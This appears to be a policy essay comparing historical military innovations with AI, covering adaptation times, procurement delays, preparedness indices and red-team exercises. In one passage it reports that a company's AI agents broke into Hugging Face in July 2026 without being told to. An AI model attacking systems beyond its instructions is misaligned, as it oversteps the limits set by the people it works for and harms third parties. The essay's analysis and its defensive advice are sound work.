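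Britain finished first, with Dreadnought in service by December 1906, 14 months after work began under Admiral John Fisher, the head of the Royal Navy. The ship had ten 12-inch guns, and its steam turbines gave it a speed of 21 knots, two or three knots more than most battleships. It made all older battleships obsolete, and Britain had more of those than any other country. Germany's first comparable ship, Nassau, entered service in October 1909, two years and ten months after Dreadnought.

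Japan and the United States were already working on similar ships, so Britain would probably have lost its comfortable lead even without Fisher, whom critics blamed for throwing it away. Britain stayed ahead by building more ships. When war began in 1914 it had 29 of the new battleships and battlecruisers (faster ships with thinner armour), and 1914-1918-online concludes that Germany never caught up. McKeon, in *Lessons of the Dreadnought*, uses the ship to argue that technological leads do not last, which is true of the design but not of Britain's lead in numbers.

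Ross argues in *HMS Dreadnought (1906)* that historians have misunderstood the ship. In his view, Fisher built it to demonstrate new technology and wanted submarines and fast armoured cruisers to replace the line of battleships. The navy kept building battleships. The British and German fleets met in full strength only once, at Jutland in 1916, and neither won a decisive victory.

A leading AI company faces a choice rather like Fisher's. When it releases a better model, it makes its own earlier models obsolete and shows competitors what is possible. Holding the model back protects its lead only if no competitor is close to building the same thing.

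### The cases side by side

| Case | What was new | Warning | Lead time | Adaptation time | What decided the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico and Peru, 1519–33 | Steel, horses and guns | Almost none | Longer than the wars | Under four years in Peru, too late | Native allies, epidemics and political division, with help from steel and horses |
| Portuguese in Asia, 1507–15 | Ships with heavy guns | Little | Perhaps two decades, less against China | By 1522 in China | Portuguese strength at sea and weakness on land |
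| Dreadnought, 1906 | All heavy guns, and turbines | About two years | Almost three years | Almost three years, by copying | The number of ships; no decisive battle |
| Bombers over Britain, 1932–41 | Fast bombers | Years | None, since both sides had them | Five and a half years from the radio test to a working defence by day | Fighters guided by radar, and bombs that killed fewer people than forecast |
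| France, 1940 | Massed tanks with radios and air support | Eight months, from Poland | Short | Under four weeks, too late | A reserve in the wrong place and a slow command |
| Enigma, 1932–45 | Codebreaking by mathematics and machine | Repeated suspicions | About 12 years, with gaps | Germany found no lasting counter | German trust in the machine and better Allied organisation |
| Atomic bomb, 1945–49 | Nuclear fission | Over six years from the discovery of fission | Four years and six weeks | No direct defence; about a decade to build deterrence | Few bombs, and American restraint |
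| Sinai, October 1973 | Missiles in large numbers | Ten years for the Sagger | Most of the war | One to two weeks | Reserves, space and improvisation |
| Gulf War, 1991 | Thermal sights, guided weapons and stealth | Five months | 20 to 30 years, by Aschenbrenner's estimate | None during the war | Technology combined with Iraqi mistakes |
| Drones in Ukraine, 2022–26 | Cheap, accurate drones | Some, from earlier wars | Under a year for fibre-optic control | Months to nearly three years | Undecided |
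| Computer networks, 2025–26 | AI that carries out attacks | Published tests | Four to seven months over openly released models | Not yet known | Undecided |

Long leads did not reliably produce large results. The American atomic monopoly did not prevent the Berlin blockade, while Germany's much shorter lead in using tanks and aircraft together was enough to defeat France.

A better guide is whether the defender can adapt before the attacker wins. French troops adapted only after losing their best divisions, while reserves and the desert gave Israeli tank crews time to learn. Iraq's army had only a 100-hour ground war in which to adapt. This pattern fits the cases well, but partly because it is easy to say that the loser adapted too slowly once the outcome is known. A forecaster would have to estimate in advance how long the defender needs to adapt and how long the attacker needs to win.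 In May 1940, most observers would have expected France to hold out much longer than six weeks.

In *The Origins of Victory* (2023), the strategy analyst and former soldier Andrew Krepinevich calls changes like these "disruptive military innovation". He finds that an innovator gains a temporary advantage and then its rivals imitate it, according to *Military Innovation on the Global Stage*, a review of the book by the historian Richard Overy (2024). By the end of the Second World War, the Allies fought with tanks and aircraft much as Germany had in 1940, but with far more of both.

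Krepinevich gives most attention to precision weapons. Only 10 per cent of the American bombs and missiles used in the 1991 Gulf War were guided, but they caused about 85 per cent of the damage. If both figures are right, the average guided weapon did as much damage as 51 unguided ones, though crews presumably saved guided weapons for the most valuable targets. By 2003 the guided share had risen to 60 per cent. China and Russia began to catch up almost at once, and Overy judges that the American lead is now small at best.

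Krepinevich thinks successful innovators need original thinkers and a clear idea of how they will fight. Overy adds that they also need the new weapons in large numbers, and he doubts that any of this works as planned once a war starts. Russia attacked Ukraine with hypersonic missiles and modern aircraft and was soon fighting a slow war of infantry and artillery. If AI follows Krepinevich's pattern, no country will keep its lead for long, but a defender in France's position would still need to survive until it could catch up.

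### Forgotten weapons

People remember most of these cases because they were dramatic, so a selection effect is likely. Suppose that armies try 100 new weapons and 10 of them transform a war. If historians write about 9 of the 10 successes and 5 of the 90 failures, 64 per cent of the 14 recorded cases will be successes, compared with a true rate of 10 per cent.

Failed wonder weapons are easy to find. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) collects predictions about electricity from the decades around 1900. Richard Gatling, the inventor of the Gatling gun, imagined an electrical machine that could kill whole armies at the flip of a switch and so bring peace. In 1911 an American magazine predicted that by 1950 armies would fight with waves of electricity that consumed everything for hundreds of miles. Nobody built these weapons. Germany lost the Second World War despite building rockets,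 cruise missiles and guided bombs during it.

A more recent example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American programme of the 1980s to shoot down nuclear missiles automatically, partly from space. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay, 2023) recounts how the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from one of the programme's advisory panels. Parnas argued that the software would have to work the first time, against missiles and decoys whose behaviour nobody could know in advance, and that nobody could test it realistically. Programmers had repaired military software in the field in Vietnam, but a nuclear war might last only 30 to 90 minutes, too short for such repairs. The United States never built the full system.

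Lindsay calls both Cortés's victory and the 1898 battle of Omdurman in Sudan outliers. At Omdurman, a British-led army with machine guns and artillery killed more than 10,000 men and lost about 50. Lindsay argues that rivals usually change their weapons at about the same time, so an army with machine guns seldom meets one with spears. This is a good reason not to treat the Spanish conquests as typical, but a weaker reason to dismiss them, because people who worry about AI are worried about an outlier.

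The selection effect can also hide major changes. Ding and Dafoe point to a review by Horowitz and Pindyck (2020) of 60 cases of military innovation, drawn from 73 books and articles. None of the 60 cases is electricity. Scholars of military innovation mostly overlooked it because it changed so many things so gradually.

### What a fair sample would need

A *reference class* is the set of past cases someone uses to estimate how likely an outcome is, based on how often it occurred in them. To estimate how often a new capability outpaces a defence, a researcher would have to choose cases by a rule that ignores how they turned out. For example, the researcher could include every new type of weapon that a major power paid to develop between 1850 and 2000, even those it abandoned. The researcher would also need consistent definitions of when a capability first appeared, when a counter worked and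 what counts as defeat. As the Sagger missile case showed, a loosely defined starting date could produce almost any adaptation time.

No existing dataset comes close. Horowitz and Pindyck's 60 cases come from published studies, so they reflect those authors' choices. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn's historical dataset shows how fast many technologies spread across many countries, but not who won wars with them. Ding and Dafoe use it to compare electricity production in Russia and Britain. The political scientist Michael Beckley studied hundreds of battles and wars between 1898 and 1987 and found that countries with more productive economies fought more effectively. His sample is much broader, but he did not measure new weapons or how long opponents took to counter them.

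A narrower reference class would contain only general-purpose technologies, since AI is probably one. Historians disagree about which technologies qualify, but nearly all their lists include the steam engine, electricity and information technology. Three cases are far too few to estimate the chance that such a technology gives a country a sudden decisive advantage. Even if none of the three had done so, the true chance could be as high as 63 per cent, because at that rate three in a row would still fail to do so about one time in twenty (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). The count of zero is also doubtful, since steamships helped European states conquer territory in Asia and Africa.

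### The comparison with electricity

Ding and Dafoe compare AI with electricity, and conclude that its military effects will be broad, arrive slowly and come partly through industry. They think most studies are wrong to treat it like a new weapon, such as the nuclear bomb or the aircraft carrier.

The Dreadnought itself shows how broadly electricity affected warfare. Electrical instruments and communications let one officer control all the heavy guns together, which made long-range fire effective. Wireless let the ships of a fleet coordinate. Electricity also lit harbours, carried army orders and powered submarines under water. It had an even larger effect through industry. Britain had 154 aircraft at the start of the First World War, and four years later its increasingly electrified factories were making 30,000 a year.

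The delay came from the other changes that the new technology required. A factory owner who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor saved little. The gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building. Inventors had produced practical generators in the 1870s, but electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power in American factories in 1899. By 1919 they supplied 55 per cent. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about 15 years to adopt it fully, because captains disliked taking orders from the shore.

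Ding and Dafoe date the current wave of AI to the early 2010s, when neural networks with many layers began to outperform other methods. If AI follows electricity's timetable, its largest military effects may not appear until around the 2050s. They argue that other writers confuse rapid progress in a technology with its rapid adoption by armed forces.

That distinction is important, but the date rests on one historical case, and they acknowledge evidence that newer general-purpose technologies take less time to raise productivity. AI also needs much less new equipment at the point of use, because people can reach it through computers and networks they already have. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, estimate that about one person in ten already uses large AI models, about three years after ChatGPT appeared. They work for OpenAI, which sells such models,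 but their interviews also support the slower view. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told them that AI's military impact would depend mainly on how well armed forces absorb it, more than on the technology.

Change that is slow on average can still include sudden shocks. In 1914, long before armies had fully adopted electricity, Russian commanders sent marching orders by unencrypted radio before the battle of Tannenberg. The Germans intercepted the messages, surrounded a Russian army and took about 100,000 prisoners. Criminals can also adopt AI faster than armies can. The hackers who used the attack program ARTEX in August 2026 did not have to redesign an organisation first. Ding and Dafoe's argument is therefore more convincing for the whole transformation of warfare than for the first serious harm.

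### Why war may be hard for AI

Lindsay gives a different reason to expect less from military AI. He describes today's AI as a prediction machine, in the broad sense that it fills in missing information. Prediction is useful only with good data and judgement about what to do. A weather model can estimate the chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella depends on how much someone minds getting wet. Businesses usually have both, because laws, technical standards and stable markets make the data reliable and the goals clear. In war, the enemy corrupts the data, and allies, generals and politicians disagree about the goal.

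Lindsay tests this against eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell proposed for tasks suited to machine learning. They include plenty of examples to learn from, clear feedback, and a problem that does not change quickly. He finds that combat meets hardly any of them, except that commanders often tolerate errors. If AI made war faster, the need for a slowly changing problem would be even harder to meet. He expects AI to help most with work that resembles civilian administration, such as logistics, personnel and medicine.

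Some of this is now out of date. In 2023 he dismissed artificial general intelligence as science fiction and said AI automated only one part of a decision. AI agents now choose and carry out dozens of steps in a network attack. The war in Ukraine has also produced the data he thought would be scarce, because it has gone on so long and drones film their own attacks.

Lindsay's conditions still help to explain where AI has advanced. Computer networks meet many of them unusually well, because a model can practise on copies of real software and get immediate feedback on whether an attack worked. Progress in hacking may therefore be a poor guide to progress in land warfare, where nobody can rehearse against the real enemy thousands of times. Lindsay also expects opponents to feed false data to AI systems and to move the fighting into situations the systems were not trained for. Attackers will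 probably use the same tactics against defenders who rely on AI.

### What no earlier case shares with AI

Germany learned of Dreadnought in 1906 and still needed almost three years to put one comparable ship into service. Anyone who has a finished AI model can copy it in hours and run as many copies as their computers allow. This helps a leader expand quickly, but it helps a thief or a rival just as much. Defenders can copy a software fix equally fast, but often take weeks to install it. Manufacturing difficulties, which slowed nearly every rival in the table, will therefore delay the spread of AI software much less than they delayed ships or bombs, though they will still delay the drones and computers that the software runs on.

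Private companies build the leading AI models and sell access to them. Electricity is a useful precedent because it was also developed mostly by civilians. In the 1890s the American naval officer Bradley Fiske complained that men the navy had trained in electricity kept leaving for better civilian jobs. Some scholars infer that commercial AI will spread quickly and narrow the gap between strong and weak armed forces. Ding and Dafoe disagree. Russia was the first country to jam enemy radio in battle, in 1904, but it had few electrical firms or engineers and soon fell far behind Britain in military communications. It kept up much better in submarines, which needed a narrower set of skills. By this reasoning, a country that can download an excellent model may still lack the engineers to use it widely, though a small group of hackers needs far fewer engineers.

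The largest potential difference is that AI could speed up its own development. Having radar or more battleships did not shorten the time needed to invent better ones. Pruet and colleagues ask what would happen if AI made research on detecting submarines ten times faster by 2030. Ten years of research would then produce as much progress as a century at the old rate. The United States is building twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. Before the last one was first deployed, detection research would be 50 years ahead of what the designers expected by the end of that submarine's life.

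This is an illustration rather than a forecast, and even with faster science, installing sensors across an ocean would still take time. But if the assumption is even partly right, the adaptation times in the table could mislead badly, because they all come from contests in which people did the research on both sides. When an MP raised the point at which AI can produce AI, Stringer told the House of Commons Defence Committee, "We are there now," but gave no evidence. Developers use AI to write code and run experiments, which is some way short of AI doing all the work of developing AI.

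AI can also act without anyone choosing each step. Ding and Dafoe name autonomy as a feature that separates some AI systems from electricity. In July 2026, a company's agents broke into Hugging Face, although the company had not told them to attack it. Sagger missiles could not act on their own in this way. Only the conquest of Mexico offers much of a parallel, since Tlaxcala's Spanish allies had plans of their own. A government facing this kind of danger has to defend itself against its own systems as well as its enemy's, and histories of rivalry between states are of little help in doing so.

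### New trends and old ones

The choice of analogy affects what governments buy. Dear, who extrapolates that AI's time horizon (the length of task it can complete) will reach a full working year by 2029, told the House of Commons Defence Committee that everyone who had bet against AI had lost. In Dear's account, sceptics said AI would not win at chess, then Go, then poker, and then that it would not outreason people, until it succeeded at olympiad mathematics.

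Dear's list of defeated sceptics has its own selection effect, because it leaves out the optimists who were wrong. Lindsay notes that military planners have expected AI to transform war for more than 50 years and have repeatedly been disappointed. Dear's measured trend is better evidence than his list. He also sensibly proposed that the committee say in advance what result would change its mind, which optimists could do too.

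Strachan had already told the committee that old trends continue alongside new ones. This is the main point on which he and Dear differ, although Strachan was describing war in general and had not yet heard Dear's forecast. He added that no armed force starts with entirely new equipment, so new technology has to fit in with what the force already owns. Later he warned that planners' scenarios are almost certain to be wrong in their details, and recommended building a system that can quickly deliver whatever the war turns out to need. He said procurement took months in both world wars.

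Dear and Strachan both want fast procurement, Dear because he trusts the forecast of AI progress and Strachan because he distrusts forecasts. Strachan's reason is the safer basis for policy, because fast procurement is useful whether or not AI progress continues at its present rate.

### What a two-year delay costs

Dear contrasted two timetables. The Ministry of Defence was trying to cut the time it takes to award a major contract from six years to two. An American defence strategy published in January 2026 aimed to put the latest AI models into use within 30 days. If a time horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows over *t* months by a factor of

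2^(t/d)

The table below applies this to the AI Security Institute's two estimates for hacking tasks.

| Delay | Growth if doubling takes 4.7 months | Growth if doubling takes 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 1.16-fold | 1.09-fold |
| Six months | 2.4-fold | 1.7-fold |
| Two years | 34-fold | 8-fold |
| Six years | About 41,000-fold | 512-fold |

Suppose officials write a requirement around a model that can complete 16-minute tasks. At the faster rate, the best models would handle tasks of about 18.5 minutes after one month and more than nine hours after two years. If the contract takes two years to sign, the requirement will be that far out of date before delivery even begins. The six-year row mainly shows how quickly extrapolation becomes implausible.

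These delays can create a larger gap than the one between rival countries. A rival whose models are six months behind faces a 2.4-fold gap in task length, while a defender using two-year-old models faces a 34-fold gap, even if its own country's companies lead the world. Comparing the ministry's two years with the Americans' 30 days is slightly unfair to the ministry, because the two years are for ships and vehicles and the 30 days are for software. A navy can buy a ship slowly and still update its software every month if the contract allows it.

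None of these factors measures military power. A 34-fold increase in task length does not make an army 34 times stronger, just as plutonium's enormous energy per kilogram did not make the American nuclear monopoly decisive. Task length does not show how many drones a country can build, whether its soldiers have ammunition, or whether a commander is allowed to act on the software's recommendations.

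Reliability is a further problem, because the institute's measure allows a model to fail one time in five. If an operation requires ten tasks to succeed, each with an independent 80 per cent chance, it would work only 11 per cent of the time (0.8¹⁰). The success rate would be higher if the model noticed and corrected its mistakes, and lower if an enemy were trying to cause them. Most of the tests behind the trend had no such enemy.

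The benefit also tends to come in steps. A model that can complete only nine hours of a 20-hour attack may achieve nothing, while one that can complete all 20 takes over the network. Growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete could therefore make little military difference for a year and then a great deal within a month or two. An armed force that reviews its AI software every two years might miss the change.

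## How defenders misjudge their own readiness

An armed force that reviews its AI software only every two years may still believe it is well prepared. Defenders in the earlier cases made three similar errors. They counted plans and equipment instead of measuring performance. France had more tanks than Germany in 1940, but its command was too slow to use them well. They explained away warning signs, as German naval staff did each time they investigated Enigma and concluded it was secure. They assumed the next threat would resemble the last, as British officials did when they used a few raids in 1917–18 to forecast future bombing deaths.

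These errors reinforce one another. A defender that has never measured its performance has no results with which to test a comforting explanation or the belief that what worked last time will work again.

### The best-prepared countries in the world

The *Global Health Security Index* (Cameron, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2019) scored 195 countries out of 100 on how well they could cope with an epidemic. Two American organisations, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, published it in October 2019. The United States ranked first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. The first reports of COVID-19 came about two months after publication.

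The score combined answers to 140 questions in six categories: preventing outbreaks, detecting them, responding quickly, treating the sick, following international rules, and wider risks such as weak government. Researchers used only public information, so a country could gain points by publishing a plan it had never tried. They invited every government to check its data, and sixteen replied, not including the United States or the United Kingdom.

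The people scoring Britain's readiness relied on public information, so the best evidence was unavailable to them. In October 2016 the British government held a three-day exercise, called Cygnus, on a severe flu pandemic. The official report concluded that the country's plans could not cope with one, but the government did not publish the report until 2020.

Averages can also hide a fatal weakness. If the six categories count equally, a country that scores 95 in five of them and 25 in the sixth averages 83.3, almost exactly the American score. Yet the weak category may be the one that lets the disease spread.

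*The U.S. and COVID-19*, the GHS Index's defence of its work during the pandemic, argues that the United States' first place never meant it was adequately prepared. The country ranked 175th for access to healthcare and scored zero for public confidence in government. The 2019 report had also said that no country was fully prepared, and that fewer than 5 per cent of countries showed any requirement to test their emergency operations centres every year. The defence is fair, but a reader who saw only the overall ranking would not have learned any of this.

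### Scores and deaths

Countries that the index rated as better prepared did not report fewer COVID-19 deaths early in the pandemic. *Should policy makers trust composite indices?* (2021) lists the United States and the United Kingdom among the worst-hit countries in June 2020. Jamaica and Fiji, which the index placed among the least prepared, had almost eliminated the disease. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (2020) found a correlation of 0.31 between countries' scores and their reported deaths per million up to 1 July 2020, so higher-scoring countries tended to report more deaths. The relationship was weak, since scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation (0.31 squared).

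Reported deaths were a poor measure, however. A country with few tests and incomplete death records misses most of its COVID-19 deaths, and the actual number is sometimes 50 or more times the reported one. Rich countries score higher on the index and count deaths more completely. They also have older populations, and age was the most important risk factor for dying of the disease.

The result also depended on the date of the comparison. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found a correlation of 0.52 between score and death rate early in the pandemic among the larger European Union countries and the United Kingdom. The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths per person.

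*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024) compares countries' death rates 300 days after each country's first reported case, adjusting for income. It shows the effect of correcting the figures one step at a time.

| Deaths counted | Change in death rate for each extra 10 per cent on the index |
|---|---|
| Reported deaths | 3 per cent higher |
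| Adjusted for missing data | 7 per cent lower |
| Adjusted for missing data and age | 10 per cent lower |

Only the last result comes close to ruling out chance.

The largest of these comparisons reached a similar verdict. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, studied 183 countries. They used excess deaths, the number above what would be normal, which reveals deaths that nobody recorded as COVID-19. To allow for age, they calculated how many people would have died if each age group in a country had died of COVID-19 at the American rate, and then took the ratio

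excess deaths ÷ expected deaths at American rates

Before the age adjustment, the correlation between index score and excess death rate was 0.11. Afterwards, the correlation between index score and the ratio of excess deaths to expected deaths was −0.39. Among countries of similar income, a score five points higher went with a ratio 0.21 lower.

This more favourable finding is uncertain. The relationship vanished when Ledesma and colleagues used excess-death estimates from the World Health Organization or The Economist, which rely more heavily on reported COVID-19 deaths. Some of the researchers also worked for the index's publisher, and Nuzzo had helped to lead the index. Still, adjusting for age and uncounted deaths is clearly right, so the early claim that preparation made things worse was probably wrong. Preparation seems to have helped somewhat, but the index was a poor guide to how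 any one country would do. The United States, for example, had only the 41st-lowest ratio among 57 high-income countries.

The parts of the index suggest why. Government effectiveness (how well a government makes and carries out policy) had a correlation of −0.60 with the death ratio, stronger than that of the index as a whole. The score for emergency response operations had almost no correlation (−0.03). The United States had plenty of laboratories and specialists, but states adopted different measures, early rules delayed testing equipment, and officials gave the public mixed messages. A ranking of countries by their AI strategies, safety institutes and budgets could mislead in the same way.

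The publishers later added 31 questions, including some on supply chains and government effectiveness. The United States still came first in the 2021 edition.

### Three out of ten

British defence is a more recent example of the gap between plans and performance. In February 2026 Jesse Norman, an MP on the House of Commons Defence Committee, asked three witnesses to score from one to ten how serious Britain was about its defence. All three gave low scores, though they were scoring different things.

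| Witness | Score | What it referred to |
|---|---|---|
| Sir Hew Strachan, historian | "The bottom end", with no number | Action taken, as opposed to the government's written defence review |
| Keith Dear, founder of an AI forecasting company | Three | A 30 per cent chance that Britain will have carried out the review by 2030 |
| Edward Stringer, retired air marshal | Around three | How the machinery of government is approaching the problem |

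Dear's score is the most useful because it is a forecast that people can check in 2030. He added that he would score officials higher on how seriously they take the threat within their present resources. Stringer's score excluded Britain's AI companies, some of which he thought extremely good. These were quick answers from three critics of the system, so their agreement is weak evidence.

Dear borrowed Stringer's phrase "say-do gap" for the difference between how profoundly officials talk about AI and how much of it British forces use. No witness said how many AI systems the forces had in service, so the size of the gap is a matter of opinion. Dear gave examples of how a plan can look like progress. The defence review calls for 10 per cent of the budget to go to novel technology, but without a definition of "novel" the ministry could meet the target by relabelling projects it already has.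 A table in the government's defence industrial strategy lists who is accountable for what, but by job title rather than by name. Dear guessed that half of senior civil servants change jobs within two years, which is as long as the ministry aims to take just to award a major contract.

Delays to the ministry's spending plan had also held up the "digital targeting web", a network meant to link sensors to weapons. Dear recalled that the review had promised a first working version by 2027. He suggested a public dashboard showing what the ministry had bought. That would be an improvement, though it still wouldn't show whether the purchases worked.

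Stringer's example was Ajax, the British army's long-delayed armoured vehicle. He complained that officials treated it as a procurement problem. In his view, they should have noticed first that the army could not deploy the land force it had promised to NATO.

### Haldane's economies

Stringer told the committee that Britain needed "a Haldane 1906 moment", a transformation driven by a politician with real power. He doubted that extra money would be well spent until that happened. Richard Haldane became war secretary in December 1905. He organised an expeditionary force that could go abroad quickly, backed by a part-time Territorial Force. The expeditionary force went to France in August 1914, so people who want military reform often cite Haldane as someone who prepared in time.

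The historian Strachan said that Haldane's reforms were "not a great plan to deal with the first world war". He said Haldane's first task was to cut the cost of the army, which he was preparing to defend the empire. Haldane later claimed to have had a European war in mind, and historians have argued about how far to believe him. Either way, his force was far too small for the war, and by the spring of 1915 it was short of shells.

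In this exchange, Strachan warned against relying on scenarios and recommended being able to deliver equipment quickly. He added that a country can prepare for one sort of war and get another. Haldane's army fits his argument rather well, since it was built partly to save money and proved useful in a war it may not have been meant for.

Reacting quickly cannot fully replace planning ahead. Nobody can build a nuclear submarine or train an experienced pilot in a few months, and a factory that can suddenly double its output has to keep machines idle in peacetime. Strachan also told the committee that a plan is better than no plan, even though events will force people to change it. Langan Riekhof and Lin similarly argue that people who have worked through a plan know what resources they have and which decisions they will face, so they can make a new plan faster when the old one fails.

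### The missile gap

Defenders can also overestimate the danger they face. Dear warned the committee against exaggerating the threat, and put the chance of a major conventional war at about 20 per cent, up from about 10 per cent a few years earlier. He gave no time period, so nobody can check this forecast as they can his other one.

The American fear of a "missile gap" shows the harm that exaggeration can do. In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead between continents. In October the same type of rocket put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. Many Americans concluded that the Soviet Union would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States and could destroy American bombers on the ground. Official intelligence estimates of the Soviet force changed greatly over the next four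 years.

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs ready to fire |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | 500 by 1961, or 1962 at the latest |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 by mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 at that time |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 at that time |

The Soviet Union had four launch pads at its operational base in 1961, or six counting those at its test site, so the 1960 estimate was at least 23 times the real number. By the end of 1961, the United States had several dozen ICBMs, as well as missile submarines and a much larger bomber force than the Soviet Union's.

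American analysts had little direct evidence of how many missiles the Soviet Union had, because U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country before one was shot down in May 1960. The analysts therefore estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could build and assumed that Soviet leaders would want about that many. In fact the first Soviet intercontinental missile was so large and slow to prepare that the leaders built few and waited for a better one. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. When photographs showed hardly any missiles, some air force analysts explained away the good news by arguing that the Soviets must be hiding them. Pictures from the first spy satellites largely settled the matter in 1961.

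A forecaster who asks only what attackers could do with the latest AI model risks repeating this error, because criminals may lack the money, skill or motive to use everything the model can do.

The alarm was expensive. In November 1957 a committee advising President Eisenhower proposed about $44 billion of extra spending over five years, a total larger than one year's defence budget, and over half of it was for fallout shelters. Eisenhower rejected most of this, but he could not reassure the public without revealing the U-2 spy flights. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, and as president he enlarged the missile programme. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs. It is hard to say how many of these were built because of the scare, since Eisenhower had begun the programme and the air force wanted more than 1,000.

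The scare also added to the danger of war. After Sputnik, the United States agreed to station nuclear missiles in Italy and Turkey, which angered Khrushchev. In October 1961 an American official announced that the United States was well ahead of the Soviet Union. Many historians think the announcement helped persuade Khrushchev to send missiles to Cuba the following year, to make up for Soviet weakness.

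Some of the American response to Sputnik was worthwhile. Langan Riekhof and Lin note that the launch led to the creation of the research agency now called DARPA. They also describe a later overestimate, when American analysts judged in 2002 that Iraq still had programmes for weapons of mass destruction. The analysts relied on Saddam Hussein's past use of such weapons, his history of deception and his obstruction of inspectors. American troops found no such programme after the invasion. The analysts had assumed that Iraq was still behaving as it had before, and the same kind of assumption has led other defenders to underestimate threats.

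### Readiness tests

A government can test its own defences before deciding whether AI resembles the bomber or the atomic bomb. Unannounced exercises are a good start because they show what people do on an ordinary day. Strachan told the committee that New Zealand once held an exercise on a Saturday afternoon to see how its government would respond to a crisis, and the pilots due to collect people had drunk too much to fly. This is an undated anecdote, but it illustrates a weakness that an exercise announced a month ahead would probably have missed.

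The evidence that exercises work is weaker than their popularity suggests. Cameron and colleagues wanted every country to hold one each year and publish the results, but Ledesma and colleagues found no clear link between a country's score for exercising its plans and its death ratio. The score depended on published evidence, so it may be a poor measure of how realistic an exercise was or whether anyone acted on its findings. The Cygnus exercise was realistic enough to expose serious weaknesses, but Britain had still not dealt with many of them when COVID-19 arrived.

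A surprise exercise can also do harm, for example by disconnecting a hospital's computers while surgeons are operating. The hospital could instead run the exercise on a copy of its network, or tell a few safety staff in advance and let everyone else respond as they normally would.

Exercises should include an opponent who is trying to win. Langan Riekhof and Lin recommend red teaming, in which a group plays the attacker, but warn that it fails when the players know too little about the attacker and act as they themselves would. For AI attacks, this means giving the red team the best models available and letting it use methods the defenders consider unlikely. The team should also report to someone other than the people who run the defence. The German navy did not have anyone attack Enigma until 1944, too late for his findings to help.

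A red team's failure to break in is only weak evidence that a defence is secure. If 20 independent attempts all fail, the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). A successful break-in is much more informative because it shows the defenders a specific weakness to fix.

Defenders should time each step of every exercise. Suppose a company's red team starts an attack at two on a Sunday morning. The night staff take 40 minutes to notice it, 90 minutes to reach a manager who may disconnect the affected system, and 20 minutes to disconnect it, for a total of 150 minutes. If the attackers need two hours to steal the data, the company loses it. Software that detects attacks twice as fast would reduce the total to 130 minutes, which is still too slow. Letting the night staff disconnect the system themselves after a ten-minute check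 would reduce it to 70 minutes, and the only drawback might be some false alarms.

The same measurements would help with slower tasks, such as installing an urgent fix on every computer or getting a new AI model approved for military use. An average can mislead here too. The slowest cases deserve the most attention, because an attacker needs only one unfixed computer. People also learn to do well on any test they expect, which is another reason not to announce it. A good result holds only for the attackers the red team imitated, so defenders need to repeat the exercise whenever a much better model appears, which may now mean several times a year.
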